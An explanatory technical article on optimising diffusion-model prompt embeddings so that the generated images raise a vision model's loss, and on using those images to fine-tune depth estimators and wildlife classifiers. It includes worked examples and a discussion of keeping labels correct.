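# Adversarially optimised prompts for generating diffusion-model training data from a model's own failures

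## What does it mean to make training images from a model's own failures?

Training a computer vision model takes many labelled images, which are expensive to collect. Researchers now make some of them with text-to-image diffusion models, programs that turn a written prompt into a picture. The hard part is choosing the prompts, because a vision model that already handles ordinary living rooms learns little from ten thousand more pictures of them. One approach is to search for a prompt whose pictures the vision model gets wrong, generate many pictures with it, and train the model further on them. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, and its experiment with depth estimation is a good first example.

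A depth estimator takes a single photograph and predicts how far away the surface at each pixel is. Yeo and colleagues started with a U-Net (a common type of neural network that turns one image into another) already trained on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor photographs, mostly of homes, each with a depth map of the true distances. They used a diffusion model to generate new pictures of rooms from these depth maps, keeping the walls and furniture in place while the rest of the picture could change. With the plain prompt "room", the new pictures differed from the original photographs but tended to resemble each other in style. They then searched for prompts that made the U-Net's predictions badly wrong. The pictures from those prompts had more complex and more varied styles, and the depth map used to generate each picture served as its label. They found 32 such prompts, generated 80,000 pictures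 and trained the U-Net further on them.

The U-Net is the *task model*, the trained vision model whose failures the search looks for and which is then trained further. The *loss* measures how wrong its predictions are. For the U-Net, this is the average absolute difference between predicted and true depth. For a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, and *fine-tuning* continues this from the existing weights on new data.

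A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the images a model trained on and the images it gets later. *Corruptions* such as blur, noise or fog are one kind, and two test suites measure their effect. Common Corruptions degrades clean images in fixed ways at several severities, and 3D Common Corruptions does the same while taking the geometry of the scene into account. After some extra training on its original photographs alone, the U-Net had a loss of 0.0235 on clean test images. Its loss roughly doubled to 0.0493 on the same test set under Common Corruptions, averaged over all types and severities, even though the rooms and their true depths were unchanged. The search for the 32 prompts used no information about any of these corruptions, so the resulting pictures may or may not help against them.

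### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model starts with random noise. A neural network estimates which part of the noisy image is noise, and a fixed rule removes some of that noise. The result goes back into the same network, and this repeats until a clean picture remains. Before the first step, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numerical vectors, the *prompt embedding*, which the network receives at every step along with the noisy image. The same starting noise therefore produces a different picture if the embedding is different.

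Because the embedding acts on every denoising step, one can work backwards from the finished picture to compute how a small change to each number in the embedding would alter the picture. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) use this method in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, and put the usual number of denoising steps in the hundreds. Yeo and colleagues used only 5 while searching and 15 when producing the training pictures. Their generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ControlNet, an add-on that feeds in the depth map as a second condition. The search changes only the prompt embedding, which need not correspond to any words, and does not change the generator's weights. In the depth experiments, the embedding was between 1 and 32 vectors long.

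CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs into a shared space where a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. Closeness therefore roughly measures how well a picture matches a description. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network as its text encoder.

### The cycle, and where the loop closes

Each round begins with a search for an *adversarial prompt*. The method takes a few labels from the training set (eight at a time in the depth experiments), generates pictures for them with the current embedding, runs the task model on the pictures, and shifts the embedding slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats these steps many times, which takes about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor, and the resulting embedding is the adversarial prompt. The method then keeps this embedding fixed, uses it to generate pictures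 for a large number of labels, and fine-tunes the task model on them.

One could then repeat the process with the improved model, which presumably fails on different pictures. Yeo and colleagues tried this for eight rounds and compared it with a single round that used the same total number of prompts and the same amount of data. The first of the eight rounds brought the largest gain, and the eight together reached about the same loss as the single round. With prompts of constant length, new failures became harder to find in later rounds, so the team made the prompts longer each time. They used a single round for their main results.

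They call their system a "closed loop". A closed loop uses its results to correct its settings, as a thermostat does, whereas an open loop runs on settings fixed beforehand, like a heater on a timer. In their system, the loop is inside the search, where the pictures are used to correct the prompt. The task model went through the process only once in the main experiments, rather than training repeatedly on new failures.

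Most earlier work with diffusion models was open-loop, meaning that it did not use the results to revise the prompts. Some researchers used a fixed template, such as "a camera trap photo of" followed by an animal's name. Yeo and colleagues call a fixed prompt like this, or like "room", an *agnostic prompt*, because neither the task model nor the test conditions influence it. Others had a language model write the prompts. The most elaborate open-loop method that Yeo and colleagues compare is ALIA, published by Dunlap and colleagues in 2023. ALIA captions sample images from the target conditions, then has GPT-4 condense the captions into a handful of descriptions to use as prompts, such as "standing on the beach looking up" for a dataset of birds. ALIA thus uses information about the target conditions, but it doesn't revise the descriptions by comparing the generated images with the target,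 and it doesn't use the task model's errors to write them.

ALIA does contain one check, a filter that discards bad pictures based on a trained model's confidence, but it doesn't change the prompts. Yeo and colleagues switched the filter off for their comparison because it could not work on their own pictures, which are designed to be difficult for such a model, a property the filter treats as a defect.

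Their system can also use CLIP feedback to steer the images towards a known condition such as fog. Without it, the search optimises only for high loss.

### Failures of the task model and failures of the generator

In the literature, "adversarial prompt" can also mean a prompt on which the generator itself fails, regardless of any classifier. Many searches look for such prompts. Using one called SAGE, Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 typically produces good pictures for "A photo of a cat and fish", but when "and" is replaced with "fighting", 97% of the pictures contain no cat.

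The two searches work in nearly the same way. Both pass generated pictures through a vision model and adjust the prompt to worsen the score. But a picture can score badly on "cat" either because the classifier missed the cat or because there is no cat in the picture. Liu and colleagues were looking for generator failures like the missing cat, but at first their search mostly found classifier errors. They therefore combined several classifiers to score the pictures and added another that they had trained only on outline drawings. In a test with 40 repetitions, adding this last classifier raised the share of finds that were generator failures, as judged by human inspection, from 32.5% to 77.5%.

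For training data, Yeo and colleagues want the images that SAGE has to discard, such as a recognisable cat that the classifier misses. A picture labelled "cat" without a cat in it would teach the task model something false. SAGE's results are encouraging because they show how readily this kind of search finds classifier errors, but a high loss could come from either such an error or an image that doesn't match its label. This second problem, *label mismatch*, also occurs with depth. The project page for *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) shows images from successive stages of one search, in which details disappear and the room drifts away from its depth map as the loss rises. Any version of the method needs some way to prevent this.

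### Earlier closed loops

Searching for hard cases and training on them is older than text-to-image models. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write down the general form. For an image x with label y, let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that count as equivalent to it, so that y is still the right label. An attack on a classifier h then looks for

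maximum over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y),

where ℓ is the loss. Adversarial training is the name for training on what this search finds. In the oldest and most common version, S(x) contains every image that differs from x by a small amount of pixel noise. Much of the later history consists of attempts to put something more lifelike in its place. Yeo and colleagues count AutoAugment, a 2018 method that tunes hand-made transformations of the training images, among the closed systems too, though they think that such simple transformations limit what it can find.

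Generative adversarial networks (GANs) allowed a broader search for classifier errors. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which a generator turns vectors from a "latent space" into images and a discriminator learns to tell these from real images, giving the generator feedback that helps it improve. Each vector corresponds to an image, so one can search for errors by changing the vector. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), a paper on adversarial training with generative models, searched for pairs of latent vectors whose images are close together but get different predictions from the classifier.

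Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This dataset does not exist*, come closer to the cycle described above. They trained a classifier entirely on pictures from BigGAN, a GAN that produces an image for a given class, and alternated between training the classifier and adjusting latent vectors to get pictures that were hard for it at that point. Their search lowers the score of whichever class the classifier currently predicts, rather than the correct class. This raises the loss while the classifier is right, but once it is wrong, the next step makes the picture easier again, which keeps the search away from pictures too hard to learn from. With a fixed set of 13,000 generated pictures, accuracy on real photographs of ten classes rose from 70.6% to 73.6%. The test set had only 500 photographs, so the gain is just 15 photographs, but their other comparisons also showed gains, of 1.4 to 3.2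 points.

Wong and Kolter used a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model with a latent space. They trained it on pairs of images, one clean and one altered, until points within a certain distance of the centre of the latent space corresponded to plausible alterations of a given image. They then used the worst of these alterations for training. On small images with common corruptions, they report better results both on the corruptions in the pairs and on others. However, the method requires someone to know what sort of change to expect and to collect examples of it.

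The search space for camera angles is quite small. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, describe a viewpoint with six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. They used photographs of an object from several sides to build a model that can render it from any other side, searched for the views with the highest loss, and trained the classifier on them. ViewFool, an earlier method for attacking classifiers, searched for bad viewpoints around a single centre. Ruan and colleagues found that training on its output made the classifier overfit to that attack, so they searched for several clusters of bad viewpoints per object. The same seems to hold for prompts, where 32 separate searches are probably more useful than one very thorough search.

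In 2022, Jain and colleagues used a simple classifier to locate a model's failures and a diffusion model to illustrate them. Yeo and colleagues instead searched for failures by optimising the diffusion model's prompt. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the journal version under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2025). The errors reported on the project page for the journal version match the preprint's depth results.

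The move to a different type of generator also changed what is optimised. Besnier and colleagues adjusted a separate latent vector for each picture, whereas a prompt embedding has to raise the loss on average over many labels and many samples of noise. The search therefore finds something closer to a style than to a single unlucky image, and each prompt can be reused to make many pictures (80,000 from 32 prompts, or 2,500 each). The method also needs no pairs of clean and altered images and no photographs from several sides, because the generator has already learned from a huge collection of pictures how fog, paint or lamplight can change the look of a room. Its drawback is the computation required, since every step of the search has to trace the loss back through the whole denoising process.

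## How is a prompt optimised to raise a model's loss?

The search looks for the prompt embedding whose pictures give the task model the highest average loss. Yeo and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem, which amounts to

choosing w to maximise E_y E_x [ L(f(x), y) ], with x drawn from g(y, c_w).

Here y is a label from the original training set, such as a depth map. The letter w stands for the numbers the search can change, and c_w for the prompt they make up. The generator g turns the label and the prompt into a picture x. Since it starts from random noise, it can produce many pictures for the same label and prompt. The task model f makes a prediction f(x) from the picture, and the loss L measures how far this prediction is from y. The inner E is an average over the possible pictures for one label, and the outer E is an average over labels. The published formula minimises the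 negative of the loss, which gives the same w.

Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so each step of the search estimates them from a small batch. In the depth experiments, a batch is eight labels and the pictures generated for them. The estimates vary slightly from batch to batch, but their errors tend to cancel over many steps.

All labels share a single w, so the average loss it reaches can be no higher than if each label had its own prompt.

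### Why words are hard to search

A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up each token's number in a dictionary, and uses that number to fetch a vector from a table. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated, so there is no gradient to follow from one to the next. This leaves only trying prompts one by one, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's dictionary of about 49,000 tokens allows some 2.4 billion prompts of just two tokens.

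Unlike the tokens, the vectors in the table can be changed slightly. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) used this to add new objects to a generator's vocabulary. Its method, Textual Inversion, needs three to five photographs of the object, such as somebody's cat. It adds an invented word, S*, to the dictionary and searches for a vector to put in that word's row of the table. The vector starts as a copy of the one for a rough description such as "cat". At each of 5,000 steps, the method adds a known amount of noise to one of the photographs and has the generator estimate this noise, given a prompt like "A photo of S*". It then adjusts the vector to reduce the squared error of the estimate. The weights of the text encoder and the denoising network stay fixed. Afterwards, S* works in new prompts, such as "a photograph of S* on the beach".

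Yeo and colleagues use the same kind of placeholder. Their prompt consists of n placeholders, and w is the list of their n vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 each vector has 768 numbers, so the search adjusts 24,576 numbers for a prompt of 32 placeholders. The text encoder combines these vectors into a second list of vectors, which is passed to the denoising network. Since the encoder's weights stay fixed, w completely determines the second list, and "prompt embedding" can loosely refer to either list.

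Textual Inversion compares the generator's output with existing photographs, so it can test a vector on a single denoising step at a randomly chosen noise level. An adversarial search has no target photograph, so the generator has to finish a picture before the task model's loss can be measured. Every update of w therefore involves the entire generation process.

### From the loss back to the prompt

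Stable Diffusion does its denoising on a compressed version of the picture, the *latent*, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Yeo and colleagues use a sampling rule called DDIM, in which each denoising step has the form

next z = a·z + b·ε(z, y, c),

where z is the current latent, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, given the label y and the encoded prompt c, and a and b are fixed numbers for that step. In its usual form, this rule adds no fresh noise along the way. For a given starting noise and label, the picture is therefore a fixed function of w, and backpropagation can compute how it changes with w. Backpropagation is the standard method for training neural networks. It works backwards through a calculation and multiplies together the slopes of its parts.

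The U-Net's loss is the absolute error in its predicted depth. At each pixel, increasing the predicted depth raises the loss if the prediction is too large and lowers it if the prediction is too small. Working back through the U-Net gives a slope for every pixel of the picture, which is how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An ordinary pixel attack would stop here and change the pixels. The prompt search continues back through the decoder, which gives slopes for the finished latent, and then through the denoising steps from last to first.

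At each denoising step, backpropagation follows two branches. One leads to the encoded prompt that the network received at that step, and the other leads to the latent from the previous step, which the prompt also influenced. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the steps and carries the sum back through the text encoder, which gives a slope for every number in w. The optimiser then changes w slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The task model, decoder, denoising network, ControlNet and text encoder all keep their weights, because the calculation needs only their slopes.

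The denoising network normally runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The sampler amplifies the difference between the two estimates by a factor called the *guidance scale*, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Only the run with the prompt depends directly on the current w.

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the forward calculation, and every denoising step adds another full set. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory needed to backpropagate through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1 at about 750 gigabytes. That is about 15 gigabytes per step, or 75 for five steps, while an A100 graphics processor has 40 or 80. These figures are rough because memory use depends on the size and number of the images and on the numerical precision, but 50 steps are clearly too many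 for one A100 without some memory-saving method.

Discarding most of the intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass saves memory but takes more time. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that needs less computation, the Shortcut Text Gradient. It runs the first part of the denoising without keeping intermediate results, keeps them for the next K steps, and then estimates the finished picture directly by subtracting all the noise that the network predicts is left in the latent. They set K to 1, so the backward pass takes the same amount of computation however many steps the generator takes. This gradient omits the prompt's influence on the other steps, but they found it good enough to guide their search.

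Yeo and colleagues run the generator for only five steps during the search and backpropagate through all of them, which they say makes the search more stable. They list the computation required as a limitation and suggest that generators needing fewer steps could reduce it. They use 15 steps to make the training images for depth estimation, so the search works on a cruder version of the generator than the one that produces the data. A prompt that raises the loss at five steps presumably also raises it at 15, but the objective does not guarantee this.

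### A worked example with two numbers

A miniature version of the system is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the label says that a wall is y = 2 metres away, and the prompt embedding has just two numbers, w₁ and w₂. The toy generator produces a "picture" that also consists of two numbers, a tint t and the distance a at which the wall appears:

t = w₁ and a = y + 0.1·w₂.

The second equation makes the generator slightly unfaithful, because the prompt can move the wall a little. A good depth estimator would predict a regardless of the tint, but the toy task model is wrongly sensitive to the tint and predicts f = a + 0.5·t. Its loss is the absolute error |f − y|.

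The search starts at w = (0.2, 0). The wall appears at 2 metres, the prediction is 2.1 and the loss is 0.1. Because the prediction is already too high, any increase in it raises the loss by the same amount. The prediction rises by 0.5 for each unit of tint, and the tint rises by 1 for each unit of w₁, so the slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The prediction rises by 1 for each metre of apparent distance, and the distance rises by 0.1 for each unit of w₂, so the slope with respect to w₂ is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. With a step size of 1, each step adds 0.5 to w₁ and 0.1 to w₂.

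| Step | w₁ (also the tint) | w₂ | Wall appears at | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.02 | 2.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.03 | 2.88 | 0.88 |

Of the final loss, 0.85 comes from a real mistake by the task model, caused by the tint. The other 0.03 comes from label mismatch, because the wall now appears at 2.03 metres while the label is still 2. This mismatch can become large in a real search, so Yeo and colleagues limit how far the search may go.

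The result also depends on where the search starts. From w = (−0.2, 0) the prediction is 1.9, which is too low, so the loss now rises as the prediction falls. Both slopes change sign, and after three steps the tint is −1.7 and the loss is again 0.88. The two runs end at opposite failures of the same model. A real network has many more directions to search, and each run reaches only a nearby high point of the loss. It is therefore worth running the search from many random starts, though this doesn't guarantee finding the worst prompt.

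Unlike the toy, the real search averages its slopes over a batch, and the slopes change at every step because neural networks are not linear. It also uses variants of the Adam optimiser, which divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size, so a number with a small but steady slope moves about as fast as one with a large slope. In the toy, three Adam steps of size 0.5 would bring w to (1.7, 1.5), with the wall at 2.15 metres instead of 2.03. The optimiser can therefore affect how quickly the pictures drift away from their labels.

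### The depth settings and their cost

For the depth experiments, the 2024 preprint by Yeo and colleagues gives a learning rate of 0.0005 with AdamW, a version of Adam that also slightly shrinks the values being optimised at each step. The initial vectors are random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the vectors in the generator's dictionary. A run stops early if the loss reaches 0.08, more than three times the U-Net's loss on clean test images.

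A prompt made of random vectors is already strange, so the images generated from it might be useful for training even without optimisation. Yeo and colleagues therefore also generated training data from unoptimised random vectors. Comparing the two kinds of data shows how much the optimisation adds.

The U-Net prompts have 1, 8, 16 or 32 vectors, and about half of the runs use 32. The preprint gives the number of runs as 32 in its appendix and 30 in its main text, but the runs it lists by length add up to 28. At half an hour each, 32 runs take 16 GPU-hours, or about 0.7 seconds for each of the 80,000 training pictures, on top of the time needed to generate it. Making more pictures from the same prompts would lower that figure but give less variety per picture.

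They also ran the search on a second depth estimator, DPT, a transformer trained on Omnidata, a mix of five datasets. Six runs for each dataset, 30 in all, produced 60,000 pictures. The search used the loss DPT was trained with, which differed from the U-Net's.

A prompt's length seems to affect what kind of failure the search finds. In a separate test, Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net on pictures from four prompts of one length and measured its loss on pictures from other prompts. The loss was lower when the new prompts had the same length as the training prompts, with one exception involving single-vector prompts. Mixing several lengths therefore probably gives more varied training data than using 32 prompts of the same length.

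### The classification settings

The classification experiments use two datasets, Waterbirds and iWildCam. Waterbirds has photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and in the training set the background always fits the type of bird. iWildCam has pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. For both, the task model in the main experiments is a ResNet50, a common image classifier, and the generator repaints the surroundings but leaves the original animal in place. The search uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, twice that of the depth search.

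| Setting | Waterbirds | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | landbird, waterbird | six animals, empty background |
| Quantity the search raises | cross-entropy | uncertainty of the prediction |
| Adversarial prompts | 4 per class, 8 in all | 4, shared by all classes |
| Vectors per prompt | 5 | 10 |
| Search steps per prompt | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Denoising steps in the search | 5 | 5 |
| Denoising steps for training pictures | 15 | 5 |
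| Guidance scale | 7 | 5 |
| Pictures added to the training set | up to 839 | up to 2,224 |

The search steps and the quantity raised are those used when the search has no known target condition. For iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues raise the uncertainty of the prediction instead of the cross-entropy, because raising the cross-entropy tended to add a second animal to the image.

Restricting the average in the objective to one class can help, as the Waterbirds dataset shows. The ResNet50 has learned to associate water with waterbirds, so a prompt for a lake makes it misclassify landbirds but helps it classify waterbirds. If one prompt had to serve both classes, these effects would largely cancel, and a lake prompt would do little to raise the average loss. With a separate prompt for each class, the search can put landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the combinations missing from the training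 set.

For Waterbirds, which has only two classes, Yeo and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy for the wrong class instead of maximising it for the right one. They call the two equivalent, and both do aim for a probability of zero for the right class, but they push towards it with different strengths. If the model gives the right class a probability of p, maximising the usual cross-entropy pushes the difference between the two class scores with a strength of 1 − p, while minimising the loss for the wrong class pushes it with a strength of p. These strengths are 0.01 and 0.99 when the model is 99% sure of the right answer, and 0.99 and 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the wrong one. The version they used therefore pushes hard on pictures that the model still gets right, and pushes less once the model is fooled. Maximising the usual cross-entropy would keep pushing hard on pictures that already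 fool the model, making them worse.

The search takes relatively more computation for these small datasets. For iWildCam, it optimises four prompts for 2,000 steps each and generates eight pictures per step, which makes 64,000 pictures just to find the prompts. It also has to backpropagate through all 64,000. The generator then makes at most 2,224 pictures for training, so the search produces nearly 30 pictures for every one that the task model trains on. By this measure, the method makes most sense when each prompt then generates many pictures.

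### Searching over real words

A method that uses gradients can still produce a readable prompt. DPO-Diff, developed by Wang and colleagues, starts from a user's prompt and asks GPT-4 for up to five replacements for each word. If every word has five replacements and can also stay unchanged, a ten-word prompt has about 60 million possible versions. This is far fewer than the full dictionary would allow, but still too many to try one by one.

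DPO-Diff gets a slope by temporarily replacing the choice of a word with a weighted mixture of candidate words. The generator receives the weighted average of the candidates' vectors. The weights can change by small amounts, so backpropagation can adjust them. The method adds random noise to the weights (a technique called Gumbel softmax) so that it can treat them as the probabilities of choosing each word. It then draws whole prompts from these probabilities and improves them by evolutionary search, which recombines good prompts, changes single words at random and keeps the best results. In a comparison of search methods, following the slopes alone worked best with only a few trials but soon stopped improving. Combining it with evolutionary search gave the best results overall.

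DPO-Diff can improve prompts or damage them. In the second case, it searches for the generator's failures, much as SAGE does. Its loss uses CLIP to measure how badly the picture fits the user's original prompt, and the method rejects any new prompt whose meaning has moved too far from the original. On 100 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, the attacks raised this loss from 0.77 to 0.94 on average, a large change given that most inputs score between 0.75 and 0.85. Across the three sources of prompts tested, human judges counted 44% of the attacks on Stable Diffusion v1 as successful.

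Wang and colleagues designed the method for any loss, so one could replace the CLIP score with a depth estimator's error. The synonym lists would be less useful, though, because replacing "room" with "chamber" hardly changes the picture. A search for difficult rooms would need candidate words for features such as lighting, materials and painting styles. Someone would have to write that list, and the search could not find failures that the list leaves out.

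The continuous search of Yeo and colleagues has no such list. Apart from the random start, almost nothing in the basic depth setup ties its vectors to real words. AdamW's weight decay pulls them towards zero, but at these settings it removes only about one part in two million per step. The vectors can therefore end up between those of real words or far from all of them, so the nearest words may not describe the pictures accurately.

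This freedom may let an adversarial search over vectors find looks that nobody has a phrase for. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe an object in up to 12 or up to 30 words so that an artist could recreate it, then compared pictures made from these descriptions with pictures made from a single learned vector. The descriptions usually captured the main features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot, which the vector captured better.

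But an adversarial prompt made of vectors makes it harder to learn what is wrong with the task model, because the engineer has to generate a set of pictures and guess what they have in common. A prompt in words, such as "a room lit by coloured lamps", would suggest a weakness that the engineer could test with real photographs, or a reason to distrust the labels before generating any pictures. It would also work in another generator, whereas learned vectors work only with the text encoder they were learned for. For fine-tuning the U-Net this doesn't matter much, because the training uses only the pictures and their depth maps.

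## How do the images fool the model and still carry the right label?

Suppose a depth map places a wall 2 metres away, and the U-Net predicts 3 metres from the generated picture. The loss is 1 metre whether the U-Net or the label is wrong. If the picture shows the wall at 2 metres, the U-Net has made a mistake and can learn from it. If the generator has rendered the wall at 3 metres, the U-Net is right and the label is wrong.

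More generally, let y be the depth in the label and y* the depth that the picture actually shows. At every pixel,

|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y*| + |y* − y|.

Here |f(x) − y*| is the task model's error and |y* − y| is the label mismatch. The search can measure only |f(x) − y|, because the true label y* of a newly generated image is unknown. It therefore raises whichever part is easier to raise, although only raising the task model's error produces useful training data.

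Yeo and colleagues describe this as the prompt fooling the generator's label conditioning instead of the task model. To prevent it, they restrict what the prompt can change, in different ways for depth and classification. The settings below come from their 2024 preprint.

### Tying the picture to a depth map

ControlNet keeps the original denoising network's weights fixed and adds a trainable copy of part of that network. The copy receives the depth map, and its outputs feed into the original network's intermediate results. The weights connecting the two start at zero, so when ControlNet's training begins, the generator behaves exactly as it did before. These weights grow during training on pairs of pictures and depth maps, giving the depth map more influence.

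A depth map leaves colours, materials and lighting open, so the prompt can change these across the whole picture without making the label wrong.

But ControlNet has only learned which pictures usually go with a given depth map, and nothing in the generation process checks the finished picture against the map. An ordinary prompt such as "room" conflicts little with the depth map because it leaves the position of the walls open. An optimised embedding can be very different from the prompts ControlNet was trained with, and the search changes it in whatever direction raises the loss, including directions that make the picture follow the depth map less closely.

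### Keeping the object's own pixels

Classification needs less control over geometry, because the label only says which animal is in the picture. To keep the original animal while the generator repaints its surroundings, Yeo and colleagues use an inpainting technique called RePaint, which needs a mask m that is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. After each denoising step, it replaces the current latent z with

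m·o + (1 − m)·z,

where o is the latent of the original photograph with the right amount of noise for that step. Where m is 1, the result is the original photograph, and where m is 0, it is whatever the generator has painted. Because the animal is present at every step, the generator can fit the surroundings to it.

Stable Diffusion's latent is one-eighth the picture's width and height, so for the 384 × 384 pictures in these experiments the mask has only 48 × 48 cells, too few to follow a bird's legs or beak. Yeo and colleagues therefore apply the same formula to the full-size picture at the end, to paste the original animal back in pixel by pixel. They got the Waterbirds masks from SAM, a general segmentation model, and the iWildCam masks from MegaDetector, which finds animals in camera-trap pictures.

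The pasted pixels don't depend on the prompt, so the gradient of the loss through them is zero, and optimising the prompt cannot turn a landbird into a waterbird. This guarantee is much firmer than ControlNet's. However, the search cannot find failures caused by the animal's own appearance, such as an unusual pose or poor light on its feathers. The method would not work for depth estimation, because the label covers every pixel and would leave nothing to repaint.

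The mask also doesn't restrict what else appears in the picture. Yeo and colleagues used ALIA's prompts for Waterbirds and found that inpainting worked slightly better without the opening "a photo of a" and the class name. They don't explain why, but a prompt that names a bird may well make the generator paint another one.

### Stopping the search early

Losses in the preprint's table of results are multiplied by 100, so the U-Net's threshold of 0.08 is equivalent to 8.0 there. Pictures from the finished prompts had an average loss of 7.63 in the table, so many of the runs probably came close to the threshold. DPT uses a different loss, and its threshold is 1.0.

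Early stopping relies on the task model's mistakes growing faster than the mismatch between image and label. But the threshold applies to the total loss, so reaching it doesn't show which part of the loss has grown.

In the toy example with a tint and a wall, this matters little because the task model is very sensitive to the tint. A search with a threshold of 0.6 would stop after two steps, with the wall only 2 centimetres out of place. If the task model were ten times less sensitive, so that each unit of tint added 0.05 to its prediction instead of 0.5, the same search would need 48 steps and would move the wall 48 centimetres. Mismatch would then account for 0.48 of the final loss of 0.61.

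A fixed threshold is therefore riskier for a better task model, because there are fewer real mistakes for the search to find. Yeo and colleagues ran an eight-round experiment in which the U-Net improved between searches, using a threshold of 0.1 for the first three rounds and 0.08 for the rest. They don't give a reason, but lowering the threshold as the model improves makes sense.

### Starting from a real photograph

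SDEdit restricts the generator further by starting the denoising from the original photograph with noise added, instead of from pure noise. The photograph already matches its depth map, and noise hides fine texture before it hides the overall layout, so the generator can repaint the surfaces while the large shapes stay roughly in place.

A setting called the *strength*, between 0 and 1, controls how much noise to add. At 0 the result is the original photograph, and at 1 the generator starts from noise alone and SDEdit has no effect. In between, the starting latent has the form

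a·(original) + b·(noise), with a² + b² = 1.

On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, a is about 0.4 and b is about 0.9 at 60% of the way to pure noise. At 90%, a is only about 0.1. A higher strength also leaves more denoising steps, so the prompt can change the picture more.

| Experiment | SDEdit strength | Main tie between picture and label |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 0.6 | ControlNet |
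| Depth, guided adversarial prompts | 0.9 | ControlNet |
| iWildCam | 0.8 | inpainting |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 (no effect) | inpainting |

For comparison, ALIA uses strengths of 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on iWildCam. The original version has no inpainting and relies on SDEdit or another image editor to preserve the animal, so it presumably has to stay closer to the photograph. Yeo and colleagues can replace the whole background because they paste the bird back in.

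SDEdit can also make prompts usable when the search has gone too far. The preprint shows pictures that no longer follow their depth maps beside SDEdit pictures made with the same prompts, which follow the maps much better. The U-Net also did better on the shifted test sets when trained on adversarial pictures made with SDEdit than on those made without it. Cleaner labels could explain this, but so could the SDEdit pictures' closer resemblance to real photographs.

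It is uncertain how much mismatch remains between the pictures and their depth maps. Yeo and colleagues write that all the generated pictures they compare follow the depth maps, but they support this with examples and do not report how often a picture fails to match. Another depth estimator could check the pictures, but it might also make errors because of their strange styles. When they ran DPT on pictures from the U-Net's prompts, its loss was about three times as high as on the original photographs. The two models may share weaknesses, or some of the depth maps may no longer fit the pictures. To find out, someone would have to compare a random sample of pictures with their depth maps by eye.

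### When the search adds a second animal

On iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues first searched for prompts that maximised the classifier's cross-entropy loss. The inpainting kept a giraffe intact, but the prompt could make the generator paint an elephant next to it. The classifier then correctly identified the elephant, but the loss was high because the image was labelled "giraffe", so training on it would teach the classifier to ignore elephants.

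The published examples of this come from guided adversarial prompts, which also steer the pictures towards a sample of 64 photographs from the target camera. Most of these photographs probably contained animals, so the steering favoured animals as well as the right place. Two of the three examples started from photographs labelled as empty. An empty scene has no animal to mask, so inpainting presumably protected nothing in it, and any animal the generator added made the label false.

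The remedy was to search for uncertainty instead of wrong answers. With seven classes, the new objective is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₇) / 7,

where p₁ to p₇ are the classifier's probabilities for the classes. This is the cross-entropy with a uniform target that gives each class a probability of 1/7. The search minimises it, and it reaches its minimum, log 7 or about 1.95, when all seven probabilities are equal.

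A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose the original photograph shows a giraffe and the classifier's probabilities for a generated picture are as follows.

| Probabilities | Cross-entropy for "giraffe" (old search raises it) | Cross-entropy with uniform target (new search lowers it) |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe 0.94, others 0.01 each | 0.06 | 3.96 |
| Giraffe and elephant 0.475 each, others 0.01 each | 0.74 | 3.50 |
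| All seven 1/7 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Elephant 0.94, others 0.01 each | 4.61 | 3.96 |

An obvious elephant has the best score in the table under the old objective, but under the new one it scores 3.96, the same as a picture that the classifier gets confidently right. The search therefore gains nothing by adding an obvious elephant. An elephant that splits the classifier's answer evenly lowers the score slightly, to 3.50, which is still far from the minimum. A picture that gives the classifier no clear evidence for any class scores much lower.

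One way to fool the model is to make the animal hard to see. In examples from Yeo and colleagues' guided search, the animals blend into the grass, and the classifier mistakes them for cattle or a dik-dik, a small antelope. The animal's pixels are unchanged, so the label is still right.

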